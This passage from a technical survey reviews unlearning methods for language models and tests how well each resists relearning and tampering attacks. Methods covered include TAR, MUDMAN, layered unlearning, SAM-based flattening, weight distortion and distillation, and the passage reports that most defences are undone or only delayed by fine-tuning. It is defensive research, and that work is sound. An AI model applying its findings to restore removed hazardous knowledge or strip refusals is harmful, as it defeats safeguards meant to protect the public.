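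The defence withstood 500-step attacks after training against 64-step ones, which is still real generalisation. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also kept the attacker's loss high for longer. The defence generalised less well to new kinds of attack. One kind brought an earlier version of the biology model back to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulations, the full 500-step attack reached only 29.7%.

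Simulating long attacks during training takes far more compute than carrying one out. TAR runs 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, 64 for each of its 750 updates. Simulating 1,000 steps per update would raise the total to 750,000, while an attacker would train for 1,000 steps only once. The attacker also chooses the length of the attack after seeing the released model.

### MUDMAN

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, made the simulation cheaper and restricted which weights it can change. The name stands for meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalisation. TAR starts a new simulated attack for every update, whereas MUDMAN trains one relearner alongside the main model in a single loop:

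1. Every so many rounds, replace the relearner with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. Compute the main model's gradient on a batch of retain text, add it to a running average, and use that average to take a step that lowers the retain loss.
3. Train the relearner on a batch of forget text, and use it to compute the gradient of an unlearning loss.
4. Divide this unlearning gradient by its length.
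5. Set each component to zero if its sign differs from that of the same component in the retain average.
6. Subtract what is left, multiplied by a learning rate, from the main model's weights.

The fifth step is disruption masking, which keeps only the components of the forget gradient (the gradient of the unlearning loss) that have the same sign as the retain gradient. For example, if a model has two weights, with a forget gradient of (0.3, −0.2) and a retain gradient of (0.1, 0.4), the signs agree only for the first weight, so the masked update is (0.3, 0). The real method normalises first, which would change 0.3 to 0.83 but leave the second component at zero.

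We can estimate how a small step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss with and without the mask. The unmasked step changes it by about $-\eta(0.3\times0.1-0.2\times0.4)=+0.05\eta$, so the model gets worse at what it should keep. The masked step changes it by about $-\eta(0.3\times0.1)=-0.03\eta$, a slight improvement. The mask also slows unlearning, since the unlearning loss falls by $0.09\eta$ instead of $0.13\eta$. These estimates hold only for small steps, and in MUDMAN the retain average may not represent everything the model should keep.

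Normalisation deals with a different problem. Unlearning gradients shrink late in the process, and progress stalls. After relearning, the smallest model's average loss on forget text was 8.51 with normalisation, compared with 4.80 without it.

Sondej and colleagues tested models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters on two unlearning tasks. One was to unlearn molecular biology, and the other was to unlearn Python programming while keeping ordinary English, so they stripped the comments from the code. They adapted TAR to use the same single loop as MUDMAN and left out its first stage, and they report that MUDMAN outperformed this version by 40%. Leaving out the first stage may not have hurt TAR much, because in the TAR paper's own ablation the biology model scored 35.5% after the attacks without that stage and 35.2% with it.

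In the ablations, disruption masking accounted for most of the gain over TAR. The simulated relearner and normalisation tended to help, but not in every combination of model and dataset. On WMDP biology questions, which the researchers used only with the largest model, all three parts clearly contributed. In a further test on cruel answers about animals, the simulated relearner did not help.

These results therefore agree with those for RepSelect and related methods, where much of the benefit came from sparing what the model uses on the retain data. The attacks here were also weak, with relearning lasting 120 to 300 forward and backward passes. The researchers tuned each method against the same fixed attack they used to score it.

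### Dormant circuits

Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning deactivates unwanted circuits (groups of weights that together perform some computation) without erasing them. Once a circuit no longer affects the output, the gradient with respect to its weights vanishes, so further unlearning cannot remove it. On this account, a simulated relearner should help because fine-tuning a copy of the model reactivates the circuit, and the developer can use gradients computed on the copy to locate what still needs erasing.

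In the network from the discussion of small weight updates, with output $w_2w_1x$, a small edit moved $(w_1,w_2)$ from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Suppose unlearning minimises half the squared output for $x=1$, or $\tfrac12(w_2w_1)^2$. The gradient for $w_1$ is $w_1w_2^2$, which is zero at (1, 0), so unlearning stops with $w_1$ still at its pretrained value. One step of relearning moves a copy to (1, 0.5), where the gradient for $w_1$ is 0.25. Applying that gradient to the main model with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0.875, which begins to change the weight that the small edit missed.

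One of the paper's side experiments fits this account. The researchers collected gradients only once, from the original model before any unlearning, to locate the unwanted circuit while it was still active. This worked about as well as the full method at first but fell behind later, apparently because the gradients had become outdated.

The hypothesis has not been tested directly, since the paper does not track a particular circuit as it goes dormant and reactivates. It also cannot cover every case, because if unlearning silences a neuron so completely that no gradient reaches it, the simulated relearner cannot reactivate it by fine-tuning that neuron's weights either.

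### Perturbed activations and layers of unlearning

Latent adversarial training replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a much cheaper attack on the model's activations. If $h$ stands for the activations and $\delta$ for the small vector that the adversary adds to them, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,h+\delta)\Big].$$

This might protect against fine-tuning because a change $\Delta W$ in a layer's weights shifts the layer's output by $\Delta W\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the incoming activation vector. A model that tolerates every shift up to length $\varepsilon$ should therefore tolerate small weight changes. But a longer attack can produce larger shifts than the developer trained the model to tolerate.

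Training against a simulated relearner has had poor results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid a combination of this method and circuit breaking. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the method among defences that had not consistently withstood relearning.

Their own method, layered unlearning, plans for an attacker who has some of the forgotten data, but does not simulate one. They suspect that unlearning a whole dataset at once creates one "inhibitor", a mechanism that suppresses all the answers, so that retraining on any part of the data disables it for the rest. Layered unlearning splits the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. The developer first unlearns A while retaining B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. Retraining on C should then disable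 only the last inhibitor and leave A suppressed.

On Zephyr-7B and WMDP, this protected A from retraining on C, but did not protect C from retraining on A. After retraining on C, accuracy on A was 43% with ordinary RMU and 26%, close to guessing, with the layered version. After retraining on A, accuracy on C was slightly higher with the layered version (50%) than with ordinary RMU (45%). The protection of A also weakened when the attacker retrained on C using ordinary text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on A then reached 36%, compared with 50% for ordinary RMU.

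If Qian and colleagues are right about inhibitors, layered unlearning adds more suppression without removing any knowledge. The one-way pattern supports their explanation, though they did not identify the inhibitors in the large model.

### Current defences under stronger attacks

Developers of defences usually choose their own attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with defences built in.

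TAR, one of the five, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The version with latent adversarial training did not show even partial improvement. When the researchers applied seven defences themselves to three models, none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability.

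TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, not whether it lacks the knowledge to answer them. TAR was always weaker at protecting refusals. In its developers' tests, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. TamperBench's results are therefore strong evidence against current defences of refusal but only indirect evidence about unlearning.

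Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied what happens when the attacker keeps training. They did not include TAR, but two of the six defences they tested, Booster and CTRAP, simulate a single step of harmful fine-tuning. Across four models and three learning rates, all 72 defended models were more harmful after three epochs than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. In several runs, the attacker gained harmful answers only by damaging the model's general ability, and one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. More often, the defences only delayed the attack.

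### Removing knowledge or obstructing fine-tuning

A model can resist relearning either because it has lost the knowledge or because fine-tuning no longer works normally on it. Much of TAR's resistance looks like a failure of fine-tuning. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-7}\approx0.0009$ for each correct token. A model that had never read any virology would have a much lower loss on biology text, because it could still predict the ordinary English words.

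In the ablation without TAR's first stage, the model scored 47.3% on the biology questions before the attacks and 35.5% after them. It had plainly kept some of the knowledge, yet fine-tuning on the forgotten subject made it worse at answering. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when accuracy on the forgotten subject stays low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful, but an oracle would not lose its general accuracy when someone taught it biology.

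The obstruction is fairly specific to the targeted knowledge. Fine-tuning the TAR biology model on economics raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Such a safeguard could still be worth having. Qi and colleagues compare claims about safeguards to a safe's rating, which may certify only that the safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

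The evidence is mixed on whether MUDMAN erases knowledge or suppresses it. The dormant-circuit hypothesis describes erasure. But the researchers also found that the best weights to edit were those that control whether a neuron activates. They suggest this is because an inactive neuron receives no updates, "effectively preventing relearning". An inactive neuron can keep all of its old weights, so the knowledge may only be suppressed.

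In the two-weight network, a single update can both reduce what pretraining left behind and give the attacker further to go. The gradient that lowered $w_1$ from 1 to 0.875, which has the first effect, also moves $w_2$ from 0 to −0.25, which has only the second. An attacker's first step from (1, 0) brings the output to 0.5. After the update, the first step brings it to only 0.20. It would reach 0.38 if only $w_1$ had changed and 0.32 if only $w_2$ had changed. Since either change slows relearning, the speed of relearning doesn't show which one occurred.

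Sondej and colleagues say Deeb and Roger's retrain-on-T test would settle whether their own method removes capabilities. But a model could also pass that test by obstructing relearning. Comparison with an oracle helps detect this, because a model that relearns more slowly than the oracle must be obstructing the attack in some way. The random network that Henderson and colleagues used is a less suitable baseline for a language model, because it has to learn English as well as the forbidden subject. A model that relearns as slowly as a random network is therefore probably already obstructing the attack.

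The definition of removal suggests a more direct test. An evaluator could use the method to unlearn many harmless facts, such as the founding dates of organisations, then fine-tune one copy of the model on the true dates and another on false dates chosen at random from nearby years. If the method had removed the facts, the model should learn both sets equally fast on average. General obstruction would slow both equally, while leftover knowledge would usually make the true dates easier to learn. Slower learning of the true dates would also reveal leftover knowledge, just as Henderson and colleagues' classifier would have revealed what it knew by always choosing the wrong answer. Equal speeds would still not prove removal, because knowledge could remain in weights that neither fine-tuning run reached.

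## Flat loss regions and the size and direction of the weight change

TAR runs 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning before each update to a model. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replaced those steps with a single small change to the weights, in the direction that undoes the unlearning fastest. They adapted the idea from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training technique that helps ordinary models generalise. Their method is one of several that try to control where the unlearned model ends up in the space of possible weights. Others push the weights far from their original values, or concentrate the change on particular weights.

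### Unlearning into a flat region

Let $L_{\text{forget}}$ be a forget loss such as NPO's, which is low when the model does not give the unwanted answers. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\delta$ is an attacker's change to the weights and the radius $\rho$ limits its total length. For a very small change, the loss is close to a straight slope, so $L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient. The most damaging change then points along the gradient and uses the whole radius:

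$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (3, 4) and the radius is 0.05. The gradient has length 5, so the perturbation is 0.05 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.03, 0.04). It raises the forget loss by about 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25. The developer then computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original weights, a shortcut TAR also uses.

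The increase of 0.25 equals the radius times the length of the gradient. Minimising the objective therefore lowers both the forget loss and its slope, so the model should settle in a flat region. This should slow an attacker who uses plain gradient descent, because the size of each step is proportional to the slope. At a learning rate of 0.001, a slope of 5 gives a step of 0.005 and improves the attacker's loss by about 0.025. A slope of 1 gives a step of 0.001 and an improvement of about 0.001, which is 25 times smaller.

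The objective constrains the loss only within the radius, and an attacker can move beyond it almost at once. Fan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 for a model with seven billion weights. The popular optimiser Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate on its first step. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, that step has a total length of about $10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84$, more than 80 times the radius. Any protection against such an attacker must therefore come from flatness that happens to extend well beyond the radius. Using a larger radius is not an easy fix, because Fan and colleagues found that 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself. They also found that 0.001 gave little protection.

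The attacker also minimizes a different loss from the one used for unlearning. The NPO loss flattens as the unwanted answer becomes improbable, so it can be flat where the ordinary training loss is steep. Fan and colleagues plotted the ordinary loss around their unlearned models and found it smoother with SAM, but they plotted it only along two random directions, whereas an attacker follows the gradient.

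The method nevertheless helped in their tests. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B, where guessing would score 25%.

| Relearning attack | NPO (%) | NPO + SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 forget examples, 1 epoch | 43 | 30 |
| 20 forget examples, 3 epochs | 63 | 41 |
| 40 forget examples, 1 epoch | 61 | 50 |
| 60 forget examples, 1 epoch | 63 | 55 |

The gain is large against the weakest attack but smaller against one with 60 examples, which is still a small attack. There, the SAM model regained 29 points, compared with 37 for plain NPO. Both models had also lost general ability, with MMLU scores of 42% and 44%. Averaging the forget loss over random perturbations, instead of using the worst one, gave part of the benefit, with accuracy at 35% after the weakest attack and 59% after the strongest.

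Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Not All Change Is Damage*. They tested NPO with and without SAM on two benchmarks and two models, and the SAM version recovered more of the forgotten material in all four cases. On TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, they retrained on 10% of the forget set and measured word overlap with the remaining forgotten answers. The overlap was 18% for NPO alone and 23% with SAM. They suggest that small perturbations do not capture the accumulated effect of many fine-tuning steps. That could explain why SAM didn't help, but not why the results were worse with it than without it. Plain NPO hardly recovered anything on TOFU in these tests, so SAM had little room to improve on it.

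There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that flatness is always desirable. SAM normally discourages a network from memorising noise. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) proved that, for a form of gradient difference in a small image network, SAM loses this effect on the forget data and overfits about as much as ordinary training. They got their best results by splitting the model in two, training one part with SAM on the retain data and making the loss on the forget data as sharp as possible in the other. They were trying to delete individual images and judged success partly by membership inference, so their findings don't directly contradict those of Fan and colleagues.

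### Moving far from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, argued that a model resists relearning when its weights are far from the original weights. They used image classifiers small enough to make training an oracle practical.

Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The forget set contained 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because a model classifies typical ones correctly even if it has never seen them. The oracle classified just under half of the unusual pictures correctly. The researchers unlearned the forget set with a range of methods, then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retain set alone.

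The attack raised accuracy on the forget set from around 50% to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking and training on random labels, although it used none of the forgotten images. The oracle's accuracy did not change. This is unusually clean evidence of suppression, because the oracle shows how much a model could learn from the retain set alone. A second stage of TAR training did not make the model more resistant to the attack. Accuracy recovered slightly less when the attacker used new images instead of ones the model had already seen.

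Siddiqui and colleagues then measured the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_{u,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

The methods whose models relearned most had generally moved the weights least. Two proposed methods aim to increase this distance. Weight-distance regularisation minimises the retain loss with an added term that favours weights farther from $\theta_0$. Weight distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the retain set to recover performance. Neither has a term that lowers performance on the forget set. The knowledge is supposed to disappear because training on the retain set doesn't restore it, much as in Lee and colleagues' procedure of adding noise and then distilling.

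| Method on CIFAR-10 | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy: before → after attack (%) | Test accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 41.8 → 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5 → 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8 → 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, had to run for a long time before it gave much protection. Weight distortion gave most of its protection after one epoch, whereas pretraining took 300. It still ended about ten points above the oracle and lowered test accuracy by about four points. In general, the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest test accuracy.

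Distance regularisation was also sensitive to its settings. On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, the regularised model's accuracy on the forget set after the attack was 74%, compared with 64% for the oracle and 93% for SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's. But when the researchers moved to the larger ResNet-34 with the same settings, the regularised model relearned the forget set, which they attribute to the lack of retuning.

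Moving the weights a long way is not enough to guarantee that knowledge has been removed. For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 5 and 2. The weights have moved a distance of $\sqrt{4+4+9+9}\approx5.1$, yet the network computes the same function. Adding noise and retraining is very different from swapping neurons, so the correlation that Siddiqui and colleagues found may hold for the methods they tried. But an optimiser rewarded only for distance could satisfy its objective without removing any knowledge.

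### Which weights change

*Distance Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, tested the distance theory on language models. It also proposed its own explanation, that an edit should change weights that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data, and turned this into a measure.

A weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the activation in input channel $j$ and contributes to output $i$. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that activation on forget and retain text. The paper defines the weight's importance to each set as

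$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change in every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap is

$$\text{gap}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

Suppose a layer has two weights, both of size 1. The first channel has activation 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has activation 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text. Then $F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $R=(0.25,\,4)$. An edit that changes only the first weight by 1 has a gap of about 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94. An edit that changes both weights by 1 moves the weights a distance of 1.41 instead of 1, but its gap is zero.

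The gap should predict resistance because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to the activation in channel $j$. Fine-tuning on retain text therefore barely changes weights whose channels have low activations on that text, so an edit to those weights persists. The argument is weaker when the attacker has forget data, which activates those channels again.

A model's weights can move far without the model losing much knowledge. In a control experiment, researchers added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving them a distance of 404, compared with 443 for their own unlearning method. The noise removed almost no knowledge, as accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only fell from 58% to 56%. The noisy model also did not improve under a relearning attack, because it had nothing to relearn. Both the distance and the lack of recovery therefore made it look robust. The alignment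 gap was 0.004 for the noise and 0.092 for the unlearning method.

To compare the two predictors, *Distance Is Not Enough* ranks 30 unlearned models on TOFU by how much they recovered when the attacker trained on both forget and retain data. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less. The paper reports −0.78 for the alignment gap and −0.36 for distance. These become −0.74 and −0.10 when it excludes the six models produced by its own method, which uses the same importance scores.

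The advantage of the alignment gap is probably much smaller than this. An appendix lists the scores and the recovery for each of the remaining 24 models. Recomputing the correlations from that list reproduces the −0.10 for distance but gives only about −0.3 for the gap, and rounding in the listed scores does not explain the difference. The gap mainly separates methods that prune weights from those that fine-tune all of them. Among the fine-tuning methods, it predicts recovery poorly, because RMU had the highest average gap at both model sizes and also the most recovery.

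The paper's unlearning method, forget-retain pruning, sets about 3% of the MLP weights to zero, choosing weights that are large and matter more for the forget data. The model then recovered less than half as much of the forgotten knowledge as it did after another pruning method that moved the weights equally far. This comparison is better evidence that the choice of weights matters than the correlations are. The next table shows the extraction strength of the one-billion-parameter Llama model as the attacker trains it for longer. Extraction strength is near 0 when the model cannot complete any of a forgotten answer and 1 when it can produce all of it unaided.

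| Epochs of relearning | Oracle | Pruning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The pruned model started at the same level as the oracle but relearned much faster, so some of the knowledge had survived. Pruning also made the model less useful in general, with a score of 0.41 compared with the oracle's 0.59. Pruning's lead over NPO is modest by comparison.

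### Delaying the attacker's convergence

Instead of looking for a property of the weights that predicts slow relearning, a developer could try to maximise the delay itself. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define that delay as the model's excess loss on the forget set, added up over every step of relearning:

$$\text{RCD}=\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\big].$$

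Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ are the weights after relearning is complete. Two models can both start with an excess loss of 4 and have different delays. The sum approaches 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 if the excess halves at each step, but 40 if it falls by 10% at each step.

Tran and Woo prove an upper bound on the delay, assuming that the attacker uses gradient descent and that the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction and a single lowest point. If the curvature never exceeds $\beta$, then

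$$\text{RCD}\le\frac{\beta}{\mu}\,\big[L(\theta_0)-L(\theta^*)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ now stands for the weights at the start of the attack. With $\beta=10$, $\mu=1$ and an initial excess loss of 4, the delay is at most 40. The bound suggests making the forget loss high and the curvature uneven. Their method does the first by gradient ascent and aims for the second by mixing fresh random values into the weights at every step, while it trains on the retain set.

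This is a weak basis for a defence of large networks. Their loss surfaces are not convex, so the route from a pretrained model's weights back to the lost knowledge may be very different from the route in a convex problem. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the delay, and raising that bound does not necessarily increase the delay.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's optimiser. On image classifiers attacked with gradient descent, the method combined a long delay with accuracy close to a retrained model's. Tran and Woo then added the method's components to two existing unlearning methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and attacked the resulting models with Adam. All six relearned faster than the versions without the components. For one of the existing methods, the delay fell from 530 to 507, even though the model produced fewer nude images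 before the attack.

On TOFU, *Distance Is Not Enough* found a similar dependence. Plain gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ recovered nothing from any model, while the Adagrad optimiser raised the RMU model's extraction strength from 0.04 to 0.60.

### Checking that the model can still learn

An unlearning method can delay relearning for a long time by leaving the model unable to learn anything. In October 2026, Li, Tao and colleagues addressed this with update-matched unlearning, which trains the model to resist simulated relearning but also requires it to respond normally to new data.

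The developer fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model on the forget data and records the change in its weights, $\Delta$. The developer then adds the same $\Delta$ to two models, the one under training, $\theta$, and a frozen reference, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood after ordinary unlearning. With $p$ for a model's predictions on retain text, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\Delta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta}\,\Vert\,p_{\theta+\Delta}\big).$$

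The first term keeps the forgotten answers suppressed after the update. The second trains the defended model so that, after the update, its predictions on retain text match those of an undefended reference model that received the same update. Suppose fine-tuning raises the reference model's probability of a correct retained answer from 0.6 to 0.8. The target for the defended model is then 0.8. If the reference had not received the update, the target would be 0.6, and the second term would penalize the defended model for learning.

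The table gives results for gradient difference on TOFU with the three-billion-parameter Llama model. Recovery is word overlap with the forgotten answers after retraining on 10% of the forget set. The last column is accuracy at sorting news stories by topic after fine-tuning on that task. The model before any unlearning reached 86.7% on this measure.

| Method | Recovery after attack (%) | New-task accuracy (%) |
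|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| With a reference that does not receive the update | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| With the update-matched reference | 25.0 | 85.2 |

Both defences cut recovery by a similar amount, but only the matched reference left the model better at learning the new task. The other defence would have scored slightly better on a test of relearning alone. The pattern held for facts about real people from pretraining, where retraining brought accuracy back to 48% after gradient difference alone and to 11% with update matching.

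The results are less impressive for other starting points. When the developer began with an RMU model, recovery on TOFU fell from 88% to 52%, which is still high. The news task also has little to do with the forgotten subject, so a model could pass the check even if it had been made specifically resistant to relearning that subject, much as TAR's biology model learned economics but not biology. Testing whether the model can learn new facts from the forgotten field would be a stricter check. The reported experiments include no oracle.

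### What remains of the small-update argument

Lee's argument that unlearning with little compute cannot erase knowledge depends on the premise that it moves the weights only a little. These studies suggest treating compute separately from how far the weights move. Weight distortion took one epoch of training and moved every weight, so an edit can use little compute without being small. Weight distortion also brought an image classifier most of the way to the oracle's resistance.

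The distance an edit moves a model's weights is a poor measure of how much knowledge it erases. Random noise moved Qwen's weights a long way and removed almost nothing. On TOFU, the oracle for the one-billion-parameter model, which lacks the knowledge, was only about 3 units from the original model, while the pruned models, which relearned faster, were more than 100 units away. The oracle's closeness is not very surprising, because TOFU's facts come from fine-tuning and both the oracle and the original began from the same pretrained weights. Nobody has shown that a model without knowledge from pretraining can also lie close to one that has it.

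The premise does describe what usually happens with gradient difference. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, studied whether such training leaves the neighbourhood of the original weights. Consider a single weight, a small distance from its original value. Let $h_r$ and $h_f$ be the curvatures of the retain and forget losses there, and $\alpha$ the share of the update that comes from the forget data. Each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance by

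$$1-\eta\big[(1-\alpha)h_r-\alpha h_f\big].$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.3$ and both curvatures equal to 1, the factor is 0.96, and after 100 steps the weight has returned almost all the way to its original value. If the retain loss is flat in that direction ($h_r=0$), the factor is 1.03, and the distance from the original value grows about 19-fold over the same 100 steps. The weights therefore stay close to their original values during unlearning when the forget and retain data depend on the same directions. The analysis assumes that every example's gradient starts at zero. It covers only whether the weights move away from their original values, and doesn't show whether the new weights still hold the knowledge.

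Chang and Khanna also proved, for a two-layer network, that examples the model had to memorise individually are easier to unlearn than examples that share strong features with the rest of the data. The unusual aeroplanes in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments are examples the model had to memorise individually. A language or a scientific field has much more in common with what the model should keep, so weight distortion may work less well on it.

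Even a model's position in the loss landscape may reveal little about what it has retained. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the accuracy of their classifiers collapsed partway along the straight line from the original weights to the oracle's, but not along the line to the SCRUB model's. *Distance Is Not Enough* found no such barrier for 42 models unlearned on TOFU by fine-tuning or forget-retain pruning, although the models differed greatly in how fast they relearned. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, connected pairs of unlearned language models by smooth paths through weight space. Along one path between two RMU models, the scores for forgotten and retained knowledge hardly changed, while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100, almost its entire range.

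The edits that moved the weights furthest also did the most damage to what the models were supposed to keep. After weight distortion and a short repair, an image classifier's accuracy was still about four points lower. A language model has far more to repair, so whether large edits that take little compute can remove pretrained knowledge depends largely on how much training it takes to restore everything else.

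## Distilling the unlearned model into new or damaged weights

Lee and colleagues' first method, Unlearn-and-Distill, replaces the original weights entirely. It suppresses a capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then uses the resulting model to train a new network from random weights. The teacher may still have the capability somewhere in its weights, but the student learns only from the teacher's predictions.

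### What a student can inherit

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal helps explain why this should work. Let $Y$ be the answer that the model should lose, $X$ the distillation text, $Q$ the teacher's predictions on that text, and $\theta_S$ the student's final weights. A student with random starting weights can pick up information about $Y$ only from $X$ and $Q$, so

$$I(\theta_S;Y)\le I(X,Q\,;Y).$$

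The teacher's weights do not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so knowledge that never affects the teacher's predictions on the text cannot reach the student. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the copied weights are a third source of information, and the bound no longer applies.

The two-weight network with output $w_2w_1x$ shows the difference. A suppressed teacher at $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$ outputs 0 but keeps the $w_1$ it learned in pretraining. A copy of this teacher already matches its output, so distillation leaves $w_1$ at 1. A fresh student at $(0.1, 0.1)$ outputs $0.01x$, and matching the teacher only moves both weights slightly toward zero.

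The bound need not be zero, because the text may contain the answer and the teacher's predictions may still contain some information about it. In the language experiment by Lee and colleagues, half of the distillation text was Korean. The student was trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next word, but it still had to learn to tell Korean from English, which the oracle never did.

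### Three teachers

The researchers used the same small language and arithmetic models as in their oracle-matching experiment, and made teachers with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget text, while an ordinary training loss preserves its performance on retain text.

A hundred steps of MaxEnt were enough to suppress Korean. They raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 of a model that assigned equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. RMU damaged English more, raising the loss to 5.46 even at its gentlest setting.

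Each student then trained on the original pretraining mixture, without labels, to minimise the KL divergence between its predictions and the teacher's. This training ran for as many updates as the reference model received in pretraining. Finally, the researchers ran the same relearning attacks as before.

In both settings and with all three teachers, the student relearned the capability more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the student relearned much faster than the oracle.

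That teacher was already poor before distillation. The reference model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems before unlearning. MaxEnt reduced these scores to 80% and 1.3%, and RMU reduced them to 62% and 6.8%.

A teacher that scores only 6.8% can still pass on the suppressed knowledge, because a student copies the teacher's whole distribution, including answers the teacher would rarely give. For example, a teacher might give "56" a probability of 2% after "7 × 8 =" and every other number 0.5% or less. It would seldom answer correctly, yet the student would learn that 56 is at least four times as likely as any alternative. MaxEnt avoids this because its target is a uniform distribution, which doesn't rank the answers. RMU scrambles activations and sets no target for the output probabilities.

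This explanation of the weak result is plausible, but one case can't confirm it. The RMU teacher was also much worse at addition, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from leaked multiplication. Lee and colleagues conclude only that distillation can depend on how well the teacher separates what it should keep from what it should lose.

A teacher could also leak knowledge through text outside the forget set. A teacher that refuses to name the capital of France might still predict "Paris" after "the French parliament met in". Removing direct statements of the fact from the distillation text wouldn't prevent the leak, because the information comes from the teacher's predictions.

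### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call this method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After ordinary unlearning has produced the weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$, the student starts from

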